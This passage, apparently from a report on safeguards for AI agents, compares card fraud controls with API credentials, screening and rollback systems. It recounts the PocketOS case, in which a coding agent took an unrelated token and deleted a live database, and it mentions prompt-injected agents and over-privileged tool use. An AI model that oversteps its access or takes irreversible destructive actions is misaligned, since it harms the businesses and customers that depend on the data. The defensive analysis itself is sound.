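3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.
4. It sent Railway a request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway's API carried out the request, and the volume turned out to hold the production data, meaning the live records.

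The deletion took nine seconds and involved no attacker or prompt injection. A cap on the number of requests would not have helped, because the agent needed only one. Railway currently allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 API requests an hour.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, objects that a language model's answer to such a question is just plausible text and can't be treated as a confession. That is a fair reason not to infer the agent's motives from its answer. But if the token had worked only in staging, such a wrong guess could not have damaged the live records.

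The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that it appeared complete. Railway then added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested through its API.

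Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Whether a narrower Railway token would have helped

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He complained that Railway's customers could not restrict a token by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root," the administrator's account with unlimited power. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens were available and that PocketOS's token had the widest access, to everything in the account. He wrote that the "right scope existed" but admitted that Railway's steps for creating a token hadn't made clear which kind a customer should choose.

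Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab on the first point. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from August 2025, already listed three types of token and warned customers not to share the one that opened the whole account. Railway's *Public API* describes the present types, which differ in how much of a customer's property they reach:

| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the live volume? |
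|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
| Project | One environment of one project | Yes for production, no for staging |
| OAuth | Workspaces or projects that the user selects | Depends on the access level |

A provider could let project tokens manage domains and still forbid deletions, but The Daily WTF's writer went through the steps of creating one and found no way to choose individual permissions. The writer concluded that a project token can do anything in its environment, so a token for changing web addresses in production could also delete volumes there. 0xsikipon, a Railway customer, reported from experience in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can create and delete volumes but can't rename them.

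Crane and Abdelwahab were each partly right. Customers could restrict tokens by environment, contrary to Crane's claim, and a project token for staging should not have worked on the live database. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage the web addresses of its live services, and the narrowest token that let a script do this was a project token for production. With that token in the file, the agent could have deleted the same volume. Abdelwahab's "right scope" would have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but not the database that the agent deleted.

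OAuth tokens might have done better. Railway gives them three levels of access (viewer, member and admin), and they expire after an hour. A viewer token presumably can't delete anything, but it can't change a web address either. Because the levels are general roles, one that allows managing domains may also allow deleting volumes.

A placeholder would have hidden this token from the agent without reducing the token's permissions. A credential proxy that allowed requests to Railway would have added the real token to the agent's request, and Railway would still have deleted the volume. Vaults have the same weakness, so Kenney and colleagues expected theirs to do little about connectors with too much permission. Setting up a proxy could still have helped by accident, because someone at PocketOS would have had to list the credentials the staging agent needed and might have left out Railway's.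 A proxy can also enforce a rule against deletions, but that protection doesn't depend on hiding the token.

### Why broad credentials persist

PocketOS was not unusual in giving a token more power than its job required. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which identities on several cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) had more permission than they needed. Unused permissions rarely cause trouble for the people who hold them, so few people notice them.

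An agent's credential is also harder to limit because the agent's task keeps changing. An agent that summarizes issues today needs to read one repository. If its user then asks it to fix a failing build, it needs permission to write code, and the next request may concern a different repository. A user who doesn't want to create a token each time will create one that covers everything.

Narrow tokens also tend to fail in ways that push people toward broad ones. Railway's project tokens can't rename a volume because the rename request doesn't include an environment for Railway to check the token against. 0xsikipon complains that the only workaround is a more powerful token. In an older Railway forum thread, *API key with restricted scope?*, pascal wanted a key for a single project but kept getting a "Not Authorized" error. Railway's staff couldn't reproduce the problem and recommended an account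 token, which most people would probably have accepted. Pascal eventually worked out that project tokens had to go in a different header, which the documentation didn't mention, and that some queries didn't accept them at all.

Agents don't reliably make up for this by using only the power they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 percent of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a study of this behavior, distinguishes five types of excess, including acting on more users or systems than the task concerns and retrieving more data than it requires.

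### Finer credentials

The simplest improvement is a key with a longer list of permissions to choose from. Stripe's restricted keys, for example, let the account owner choose no access, read access or write access for each type of record. The agent that looks up charges could have a key that only reads charges. Hidden instructions in a web page could still lead the agent to attempt a refund, but Stripe would refuse the request. Cloudflare lets customers limit a token for its Flagship service to a single permission or app, and optionally to certain IP addresses and a limited period.

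A fixed list of permissions can't cover every task. OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, a standard published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets a program request access in more detail than a scope's name allows. The request contains one or more entries, each with a type that the API provider defines. An entry can list the permitted actions, the kinds of data and the specific resource. The standard's examples include permission to transfer 45 euros to a named merchant, and permission to read one directory and write to one file. The payment permission is about as narrow as Stripe's payment token.

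The standard supplies a format, but each provider still has to define the types and enforce them at every call. Few agent tools use OAuth so far. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to services. Of these, 88 percent required credentials and 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5 percent used OAuth in any form.

With both of these methods, the provider has to issue a new credential for each new set of limits. Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere described in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without asking the provider. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose a developer has a macaroon for a file service and wants an agent to have only part of its power:

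1. The service has a secret key k. It issues the macaroon with an identifier and a signature, s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier).
2. The developer adds the condition "read only" and computes a new signature, s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only").
3. The developer adds "expires at 5 pm" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 5 pm").
4. The agent receives the identifier, both conditions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁.
5. When the agent makes a request, the service starts from k, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s₂. If they match, it checks that the request meets both conditions.

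The agent can add conditions before it passes the macaroon to a second agent, but it can't remove any. To drop the expiry time it would need s₁, and it can't compute s₁ from s₂. Fly.io, the company that built Tokenizer, uses macaroons for its own API. A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals one can use it within its conditions. The service must also be able to check each condition a holder adds.

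Ganesan's design for agents, which has not yet been implemented, applies the same principle with signed permissions. An agent may hand part of its task to another agent if its own permission allows this, but the second agent's permission can't cover more services or actions, or last longer, than the first one's.

Someone the attacker can't influence has to narrow the macaroon's permissions. If the developer does this before the agent starts, an attacker's hidden instructions can't restore the removed permissions. If the agent holds the full macaroon and is supposed to narrow it when appropriate, those instructions may lead it not to.

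Even a very fine-grained scope mostly specifies operations and resources. It can limit an agent to one mailbox, but the agent that gave 124 email records to a stranger needed to read the mailbox they came from to do its work. To prevent the disclosure, the mail service would have needed information about whom the agent was reading for.

### Harmless API keys and dangerous cards

Some API credentials are less dangerous than any card token. The FRED key in Corvic AI's tests opens a database of public economic statistics, and a thief could do little more with it than use up the owner's quota. A GitHub token that can only read one public repository gives access only to what is already on the web.

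Other stolen credentials mainly cause financial loss, as stolen cards do. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway itself. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Incident Report* that the attack affected at most about 100,000 workspaces. The attackers obtained variables that customers had stored there, which often include API keys and passwords. Datta (2026) notes in *Railway's security incident* that developers reported unexpected use of their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenRouter, which charge for each use of a model. The damage from such a key is largely a bill, and a spending limit can work much as it does for a card. However, customers may also have stored Prisma database passwords there. Datta warns that anyone with such a password can read and change the whole database, because Prisma offers no way to make the password read-only or restrict it to certain tables.

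A card with a high limit can also cause serious harm. If a small firm loses $100,000 through a company card, it may be unable to pay its staff that month, and getting the money back later won't undo all the harm. Stripe's shared payment token doesn't guarantee a low limit either, because Stripe's documentation states no upper bound for the maximum amount. A pre-release version of Stripe's programming library also has a field for an interval after which the limit resets, so a token for $120 a month would permit $1,440 over a year.

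The application that requests a Stripe token chooses the token's limits, which then bind the seller. Its request includes an API credential, which in Stripe's sample is the account's secret key. If hidden instructions lead the application to name a different shop and a maximum of $5,000, the token will still restrict payment to one seller and a maximum amount, but the attacker will have chosen both.

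## Screening each action before it happens

A payment token's limits don't distinguish a thief's charge from the customer's, so either can charge $120 under a $120 limit. The card issuer also examines each charge while the customer waits and can refuse it. Most APIs have no such check, and the service carries out a request if the credential is valid and its scope covers the operation.

### How an issuer scores a charge

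When the customer buys the $120 boots, the issuer receives a short message in a format that banks around the world share. It gives the amount, the merchant and its line of business, the country, and the way the customer supplied the card. The decision goes roughly like this:

1. The card network calculates a risk score and sends it along with the message. Visa's *Risk Essentials* describes a score based on fraud across Visa's whole network and on up to two years of the account's history. Mastercard (2024) names account, purchase, merchant and device information as the inputs to its own score.
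2. The issuer combines the score with facts of its own, such as the balance and whether the customer has reported the card lost.
3. The issuer approves the charge, declines it, or challenges the customer to prove who they are, for instance by confirming the purchase in the bank's app. For online purchases the challenge usually comes just before the shop requests the money.
4. In the following weeks the cardholder reads the statement and may dispute the charge. The issuer records the outcome.

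Engineers use the recorded outcomes as training data. They label confirmed fraud and disputed charges as bad and the rest as good, then fit a statistical model that estimates how likely a new charge is to turn out bad. If thieves have often used a new device to order expensive boots to a new address, the model gives the next such order a high score.

These labels arrive late and contain errors. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* explains that a fraud model has to work with partial information because a dispute may come weeks after the payment. Nobody finds out whether a declined charge was genuine. Some cardholders also dispute purchases simply because they don't recognize them, as Monica Eaton of the chargeback company Chargebacks911 mentions in The Green Sheet's *Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute*.

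### Fraud rates, speed and wrong declines

Mastercard says it produces its score in under 50 milliseconds, and PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* reports that Visa's system checks over 500 attributes of a payment in about one millisecond. Stripe runs a similar system, Radar, on the merchant's side of the payment, which assesses more than 1,000 characteristics in less than 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

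Fraud is rare among completed card payments. EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Union's banking regulator and the euro area's central bank, counts about 17 million fraudulent payments among the 111 billion made with European cards in 2024. The American figures below come from the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, which surveys large debit card issuers. The French figures come from the Banque de France's *À l'occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l'Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026).

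| Payments | Fraudulent share by number | Fraudulent share by value |
|---|---|---|
| European cards, all payments, 2024 | 0.015% | 0.033% |
| European cards, remote payments, 2024 | 0.068% | 0.091% |
| European cards, in-person payments, 2024 | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| US debit cards, networks that carry most online payments, 2023 | 0.12% | 0.179% |
| French cards, all payments, 2025 | not given | 0.047% |
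| French cards, internet payments, 2025 | not given | 0.124% |

These rates count fraud that got past the screening, so attempted fraud must be more common. The French rate for all card payments is the lowest on record, but American debit losses rose from 7.8 to 17.6 cents per $100 between 2011 and 2023.

Challenges seem to reduce fraud. European law requires a strong identity check for many online payments, with a code valid only for the stated amount and payee. The EBA and ECB found that card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher for payments where the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply, than for domestic payments. But cross-border purchases are probably riskier for other reasons too.

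Screening also stops some honest customers. Stripe reports that Radar blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments, and the issuer may then decline others. Suspected fraud is the second most common reason for declines worldwide, according to Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025). Visa's *Fraud and risk* reports that merchants' wrong declines are still increasing even though overall fraud has fallen for two years. Some wrong declines are avoidable. Visa cites a Latin American issuer that cut its own by 90 percent after changing how it used Visa's tools.

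A wrong decline costs the issuer little. US issuers received an average fee of 34 cents per debit payment in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. The Green Sheet's *Banks losing $160,000 a year* (2026) reports an estimate by BPC, a payment technology company, that issuers lose an average of $160,000 each a year in such fees to wrong declines. The merchant may lose the whole sale, but the customer often pays with another card.

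### Whether an API provider could screen the same way

Abdelwahab sums up how Railway's API has always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs." A mutation is a request that changes something, and customers' deployment scripts rely on it running when called. To check each call before running it, as a card issuer checks each payment, a provider would want five things that card payments already have: a single decision point, a standard message, many comparable transactions, labeled outcomes and a way to decline with little disruption.

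An issuer receives every charge on its card, whichever shop sends it. An agent's calls go to many services, and each service records only the calls it receives. If an agent copies a private file from one service and posts it on another, neither has a record of the whole leak. Even a single provider may have several interfaces. Railway's dashboard had protections against accidental deletion, but the PocketOS agent bypassed them by calling the API directly. A credential proxy is a better place for a check because it handles every call that needs a key from it, but it does this for only one developer or company.

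The standard message is harder to reproduce. A charge of $120 means much the same thing at every shop, whereas each API has its own operations. The request that deleted the PocketOS volume contained little more than the name of the operation and an identifier for the volume. To recognize it as a mistake, a screening system would have needed information that the volume held live bookings and that the agent was supposed to be working in staging. Railway could perhaps have looked up the first fact, but it had no way to know the second. The Model Context Protocol makes the request easier to read but doesn't show how the call would affect the business.

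Large API providers come closest to the card networks in volume. Mastercard helps banks score 143 billion payments a year, and a boot purchase resembles millions of others. A large API provider also handles enough calls to notice when traffic from a key suddenly jumps to a hundred times its usual level. Single requests are harder to compare, because the same request to delete a database may be a nightly cleanup of test data for one team and a disaster for another.

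Cardholders supply labels because they receive a statement and can get their money back by reporting a bad charge. The owner of an API credential receives no such statement. PocketOS noticed its loss because reservations vanished, but someone whose agent gives email records to a stranger may never find out. When an owner does complain, the provider's log shows a valid request but not whether the agent misread its task, followed an attacker's instructions or did what its user asked.

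Finally, declining an API call can itself do damage. A provider that refuses one step of a deployment may leave a customer's system half updated. An agent may also treat the refusal as a problem to solve, as the PocketOS agent did with its credential mismatch. A shopper may also try a second card after a decline, but that card's issuer will screen the charge too.

### Thieves and tricked payers

Even where all five conditions hold, screening is better suited to detecting thieves than to detecting rightful users who have been tricked. The EBA and ECB report that in over 90 percent of card fraud by value, the fraudster gave the payment order. For bank transfers, by contrast, 74 percent of fraud by value in 2024 involved a fraudster persuading the account holder to send the money.

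In France, fraud by manipulation rose by 34 percent in 2025 to €516 million, according to the Banque de France, even as the card fraud rate fell to a record low. Transfers made up €376 million of that sum. Account holders deceived by a caller posing as their bank use their own phones and can pass the identity check, so the bank can't detect the fraud by looking for an unfamiliar device or a failed login. An agent hijacked by prompt injection likewise sends its requests from the usual machine with the right credential. Transfers differ from card payments in other ways, including their much larger average size, so the figures don't isolate the effect of manipulation. But they do suggest that a card issuer's success against stolen card numbers is a poor guide to how well a provider could screen a hijacked agent.

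### A base-rate example

A detector that is right nearly all the time can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents make a million API calls, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 90 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It would flag 9 harmful calls and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

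In general, if p is the share of calls that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless calls that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). With the same detector and different values of p, a million calls or payments give these results:

| Harmful cases per million | Where the rate comes from | True alarms | False alarms | Real share of alarms |
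|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Assumed | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 154 | All European card payments | 139 | about 1,000 | 12% |
| 500 | Assumed | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 680 | Remote European card payments | 612 | about 1,000 | 38% |
| 1,200 | US debit payments on the networks in the table above | 1,080 | about 1,000 | 52% |

So card screening has a base-rate problem as well, and at the overall European rate seven alarms out of eight would be false. Issuers can live with this because a wrong decline is cheap and a challenge is cheaper still. (Their true share of real alarms should also be higher than in the table, which leaves out the fraud attempts that they stopped.)

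False alarms add up over an agent's task. If a coding agent makes 200 calls to finish a job and each harmless call has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. A developer who has to approve a harmless request in nearly one in five jobs may soon approve every request without reading it.

The 0.1 percent false alarm rate is probably optimistic, too. It matches Stripe's figure for Radar, and Stripe has billions of payments to learn from. In Stripe's illustration of the problem, a detector wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate payments. At that rate, the million API calls would produce about 10,000 false alarms for the same 9 true ones.

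With 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, screening is still worthwhile if preventing one harmful call outweighs about 111 unnecessary interruptions, as it clearly does when that call would delete a company's only database.

A provider can also raise the share of alarms that are real by screening fewer calls. Suppose that all 10 harmful calls are deletions and that the million calls include only 1,000 deletions. A detector that screens only deletions gives 9 true alarms and about one false alarm. Card issuers benefit from a similar concentration of risk, since remote payments are about 18 percent of European card payments but about 83 percent of the fraudulent ones. This approach works when the harm comes from a recognizable kind of request, such as deleting a volume, but it helps much less when an agent that reads a mailbox every day reads it one day for the wrong person.

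### Usage alerts, spending caps and leaked keys

API providers run some checks that resemble parts of card screening. The simplest is a usage alert, which compares a customer's calls or costs with a set level or recent history and notifies the owner of a jump. It is suited to catching a thief who uses a stolen key as heavily as possible. But the key keeps working until somebody responds to the alert, and in one case charges for Google's Gemini models reached $82,314 and nothing stopped the spike. An alert based on volume also would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request.

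A spending cap goes further, since the provider refuses calls once the bill reaches a limit. For a service that charges by use, such as a language model, this closely resembles a card's credit limit. But if the provider adds up usage with a delay, the bill can pass the cap before the refusals start. A cap also blocks the owner's legitimate calls, so a company whose product depends on the service may set it high or leave it off. And it limits only spending, while deleting a volume or reading a private file may cost almost nothing.

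Some providers automatically cancel keys that appear in public. GitHub, for example, searches public code for strings in the formats of known API keys and notifies the issuing companies, which can then revoke the keys. This is like a card issuer canceling card numbers it finds for sale. The search only finds keys that have a recognizable format and appear somewhere the scanner looks, so it misses a key in a stranger's private log.

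Alerts and revocation miss some misuse of stolen keys. After the October attack on Railway, developers reported unexpected use of their keys for AI models, so the providers evidently had not blocked all of it. Such reports may overstate how often these measures fail, because people rarely write about a stolen key that stopped working before the thief could use it.

Revocation also deals only with theft, so it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from making harmful calls through a proxy. The closest check to a challenge is a request for confirmation, which Railway's dashboard assistant makes. Abdelwahab writes that the assistant holds all destructive operations for the user to review. But an agent with its own token and direct API access doesn't have to use that assistant.

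### Card screening when the shopper is an agent

Card screening itself becomes harder when the customer sends an agent to buy the boots. Many fraud models, especially those on the merchant's side, use signs of how a person shops, and tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* goes through what happens to them:

- The device and network address belong to a data center instead of the customer's phone or home.
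- Mouse movements and pauses are missing or come from software.
- The agent may go from search to checkout in 400 milliseconds, which sets off rules against unusually fast purchases.
- One company's agents may place thousands of orders an hour for different cardholders from the same group of addresses.

The last of these looks much like card testing, in which criminals try large numbers of stolen card numbers at a shop to see which still work. Eaton says older fraud tools are already declining legitimate purchases by agents for this sort of reason, though she gives no figures.

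The fraud prevention company SEON thinks less has changed. Its *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer* agrees that merchants can no longer rely on whether a checkout looks human, but argues that most other signals describe the customer and remain useful, such as the age of an email address or its connection to earlier fraud. A $400 order with a three-day-old email address and an internet phone number is suspicious whoever fills in the form. *Rethinking Fraud Prevention for Agentic Commerce*, from another vendor, Sardine, is less optimistic, because signals in agent purchases may be missing or may describe an intermediary instead of the user. How many signals remain useful probably depends on what the agent's operator passes on. The issuer should lose fewer signals than the merchant, since it still knows the account's history, the amount and the shop.

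There is little good evidence yet on how much fraud this causes. Deloitte reports that fraud rose by 37 percent from the second to the third quarter of 2025 at merchants that get a notable volume of visitors from AI tools. However, a person who follows a link from a chatbot may still do the buying, so this figure doesn't measure fraud in purchases made by agents.

Merchants have not settled on a response. In a survey by the security company Darwinium, described in The Paypers' *Darwinium research exposes fraud blind spots as agentic commerce grows*, 48 percent of organizations allowed legitimate agent traffic by default and monitored it, while 31 percent blocked it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026), based on an interview with a Visa executive in October, still lists recognizing legitimate agents without weakening fraud controls as an unresolved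 problem. Registered agents could identify themselves with a cryptographic signature and present a signed record of what the user wanted. Merchants would still have to judge every unregistered agent, and if they simply exempted anything that calls itself a shopping agent from fraud controls, fraudsters could easily pose as one.

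## Reversing an action after it happens

When an issuer approves a bad charge, the cardholder can dispute it weeks later and often gets the money back while the banks resolve the dispute. The owner of an API credential has no general right to dispute a call made with it. How much the owner can recover depends on what the call did and what data the provider kept.

### A chargeback step by step

Suppose a thief orders the $120 boots with a stolen card number, and the cardholder finds the charge on a statement. On Visa's network, a fraud dispute follows a sequence that Valitor, an acquirer, sets out for its merchants:

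1. The cardholder complains to the issuer. Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes for merchants, gives the usual limit as 120 days. The issuer checks whether the complaint fits one of Visa's permitted grounds.
2. The issuer sends the transaction back to the acquirer, which takes $120 out of the shop's account. The cardholder receives a provisional credit, which the issuer can still withdraw.
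3. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence to its acquirer. If the boots went to the cardholder's own billing address, for example, a signed proof of delivery may help. The acquirer has 30 days to challenge the dispute.
4. The issuer has another 30 days to accept or reject the challenge.
5. After a rejection, the acquirer has 10 days to ask Visa for arbitration. Visa's ruling costs $600, five times the price of the boots.

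A dispute over faulty or missing goods has one more stage. The acquirer responds first, and the issuer then decides whether to pursue the case. Visa (2017) allows 30 days for each of the three stages before arbitration. A case can take 220 days to reach Visa if everyone uses the full time allowed.

Mastercard's procedure is similar. The company's *Dispute Resolution Cycle* describes the main stages as transfers of funds. The chargeback moves money from the acquirer to the issuer, and the merchant's reply, called a second presentment, moves it back. If the two banks still disagree, Mastercard decides. Disputes are routine for the networks. Visa processed 106 million in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019.

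### Why a chargeback is not an undo

After all these steps, the thief still has the boots, and the shop may have lost both the boots and the $120, as Visa warns in its guide for merchants. Which party finally pays depends on further rules. A chargeback compensates for the purchase with a second movement of money that offsets the first, but it doesn't restore the situation before the purchase the way an undo would.

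Compensation works well here because the cardholder's loss is an entry in a ledger. Any $120 can replace the missing $120, and the record of the original transaction shows how much to return and which banks to involve. The parties have also agreed to this in advance. Visa's rules bind the banks in its network, and the shop's contract with its acquirer sets out what the shop owes after a dispute. The acquirer can take the money without asking the shop again, and if the shop's account is empty, the acquirer must cover the amount.

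Compensation can still go wrong when two parties attempt it separately. If the shop refunds the boots after the issuer has started a dispute, the cardholder may be refunded twice, so Visa (2019) tells merchants not to issue a refund at that point.

### Three classes of API action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo. First, someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Second, the person or program that made the change must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The sale of the boots fails the third condition once the shop has shipped them.

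By these conditions, API actions fall into three broad classes:

| Class | Action | What a reversal needs | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Deleting a file that the provider keeps for a while | The provider's copy and permission to restore it | Until the provider erases the copy |
| Can be undone | Editing a private file | A copy saved before the edit | Until someone else reads or changes the file |
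| Can only be compensated | Booking a flight | The confirmation number and a way to cancel, often for a fee | Until the airline's deadline |
| Can only be compensated | Charging a customer by mistake | The charge's identifier and enough money for a refund | Until the missing money causes further harm, such as a bounced rent payment |
| Neither | Sending private email records to a stranger | Nothing would be enough | None after delivery |
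| Neither | Sending an insulting message to a client | Nothing would be enough | None once the client has read it |

A leaked API key is unusual because its owner can cancel it. A stranger who has seen the key still knows the string but can no longer use it. No such remedy exists for a leaked medical record or private email.

Waghmare and Sufi applied a finer version of this scheme to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labeled 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. These labels are judgments. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI model, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class.

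The labels are hard to settle partly because the same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. A draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a draft in a rich text editor was lost in all three. A rule that always treats "close tab" as harmless, or always as irreversible, would therefore sometimes be wrong.

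### Railway's 48-hour delay

Before PocketOS lost its database in April 2026, Railway customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but deletions requested through the API were immediate, with no way to undo them. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour wait, according to Abdelwahab. It now marks the volume as deleted and erases it after the wait ends.

Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. The agent's request had set off a chain of deletions that made the volume's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, although Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. Without the delay on backups, a customer could lose both a volume and the means of restoring it in one request.

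The delay would probably have saved PocketOS much of its trouble, because the loss was obvious by the next day, with time left to cancel the deletion. But 48 hours is short for a loss that nobody notices at once. If an agent deletes an archive at six on Friday evening, the delay ends at six on Sunday, before the staff return to work. The delay also protects only against deletion, so it wouldn't prevent the harm from an agent copying a database to a stranger.

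A delay offers even less protection if the credential that requests a deletion can also end the wait early. An agent trying to clear an obstacle, or an attacker directing it, could then complete the deletion with a second request.

### What a delay costs

Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast." Delaying deletion means somebody has to store the data in the meantime. Suppose a team tests its software 50 times a day and creates and deletes a 10-gigabyte volume each time. With a 48-hour wait, about 100 volumes, or a terabyte of data, would be awaiting deletion at any moment. Deployment scripts may also need a deletion to take effect before the next step.

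Sometimes people want data gone immediately. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark task in which staff have committed passwords to a code repository. The agent has to list the passwords so that someone can replace them, then erase every trace of them, including in old file versions that no branch refers to any longer. It also has to rescue some colleagues' unfinished work, which survives only in such versions. Erasing these versions first would destroy that work for good, but keeping everything in case of mistakes would leave the passwords available to anyone who can read the repository.

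A provider could make an exception and allow immediate deletion when a person confirms it. The confirmation would have to happen where the agent can't reach it, such as in an app on the owner's phone. Otherwise the exception would recreate the gap between Railway's dashboard and its API.

### GoEx and the idea of an undo for agents

Researchers at Berkeley proposed a general undo for agents in 2024. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, describe a program that carries out the actions a language model proposes. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or commands before running them, which is difficult because code is hard to read. Patil and colleagues suggested letting the model act first and having a person judge the result. (They also proposed giving the model dummy API keys, as the later credential proxies do.)

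To make this safe, they combined two ideas, an undo and what they call damage confinement. GoEx can undo a database change in two ways:

- In reversal, the model writes an opposite command along with each command. GoEx tries the pair on a small mock database to see whether they cancel out.
- In versioning, the database holds the change open as an unfinished transaction until the user accepts it or rolls it back.

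Versioning guarantees a return to the earlier state, but other users may have to wait while the transaction is open. Reversal avoids the wait but depends on the model writing a command that correctly undoes the action. For an email account, where GoEx doesn't control the server, Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy of each message before deleting it.

Damage confinement is for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The user limits the worst case in advance, for instance by letting the agent read mail but not send it. In the GoEx paper's example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account. In practice this means giving the agent a narrower scope, so when an action can't be undone, GoEx depends on the same limits that apply to any other API credential.

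Patil and colleagues reported no recovery rates. They gave deleting a sent Slack message as an example of an undo, but Waghmare and Sufi classify a message meant for outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is better for judging risk, because the recipient may read the message before the sender deletes it.

### Rollback systems of 2025 and 2026

Several later systems keep a record of an agent's actions and work backward through it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two, SagaLLM (2025) and STRATUS. SagaLLM has a language model plan a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a stack of completed actions and can reverse them.

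*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the work of reversing actions out of the language model and into ordinary code. The system logs every tool call and pairs each tool with one that offsets it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight." When a call fails, the system retries it and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the offsetting calls, starting with the one for the most recent action, because later actions may depend on earlier ones.

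In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time. The test made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and an ordinary agent in none. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all three systems failed every time. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and both models are now well behind the best. RAC did better on simulated customer service tasks, succeeding in 97 percent of them for an airline, 100 percent for a shop and 99 percent for a telephone company. The ordinary agent scored 82, 90 and 45 percent. In these tasks, an agent could also succeed by handing the customer to a human, as long as it left no stray changes behind.

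When RAC finds no offsetting tool, it also makes the risky assumption that the original action had no side effects. An agent that had emailed the travelers about their flights could cancel the bookings and report a complete rollback, even though the travelers still had the emails. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification needs more work.

AgentRewind restores saved copies instead of running opposite commands. At each step, it records the text in the agent's view and the changes to its working files. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier step, with a note about what went wrong. In one task, an agent had to repair a program for astronomical images while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent without AgentRewind tried to damage the files again by hand,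 but the new versions didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

AgentRewind returns both an agent's view of events and its working files to an earlier state. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same check five times in a row, and continued each run with and without AgentRewind. The agent completed the task in 30 percent of cases with AgentRewind and 8 percent when it just kept trying. On all 82 tasks in their benchmark, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. When they restored the agent's view but left the changed files in place, the rate fell to 43.9 percent, lower than with no rewind at all. API calls could create the same mismatch, because AgentRewind can't undo network requests or anything else outside the working files.

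These results come from failures that the agent could detect. RAC mainly reacts to error messages, and AgentRewind was tested with a checker that showed the agent what was still wrong. When hidden instructions lead an agent to refund a Stripe charge, Stripe reports success, so neither system would have an obvious trigger for a rollback. A person would have to notice the refund first.

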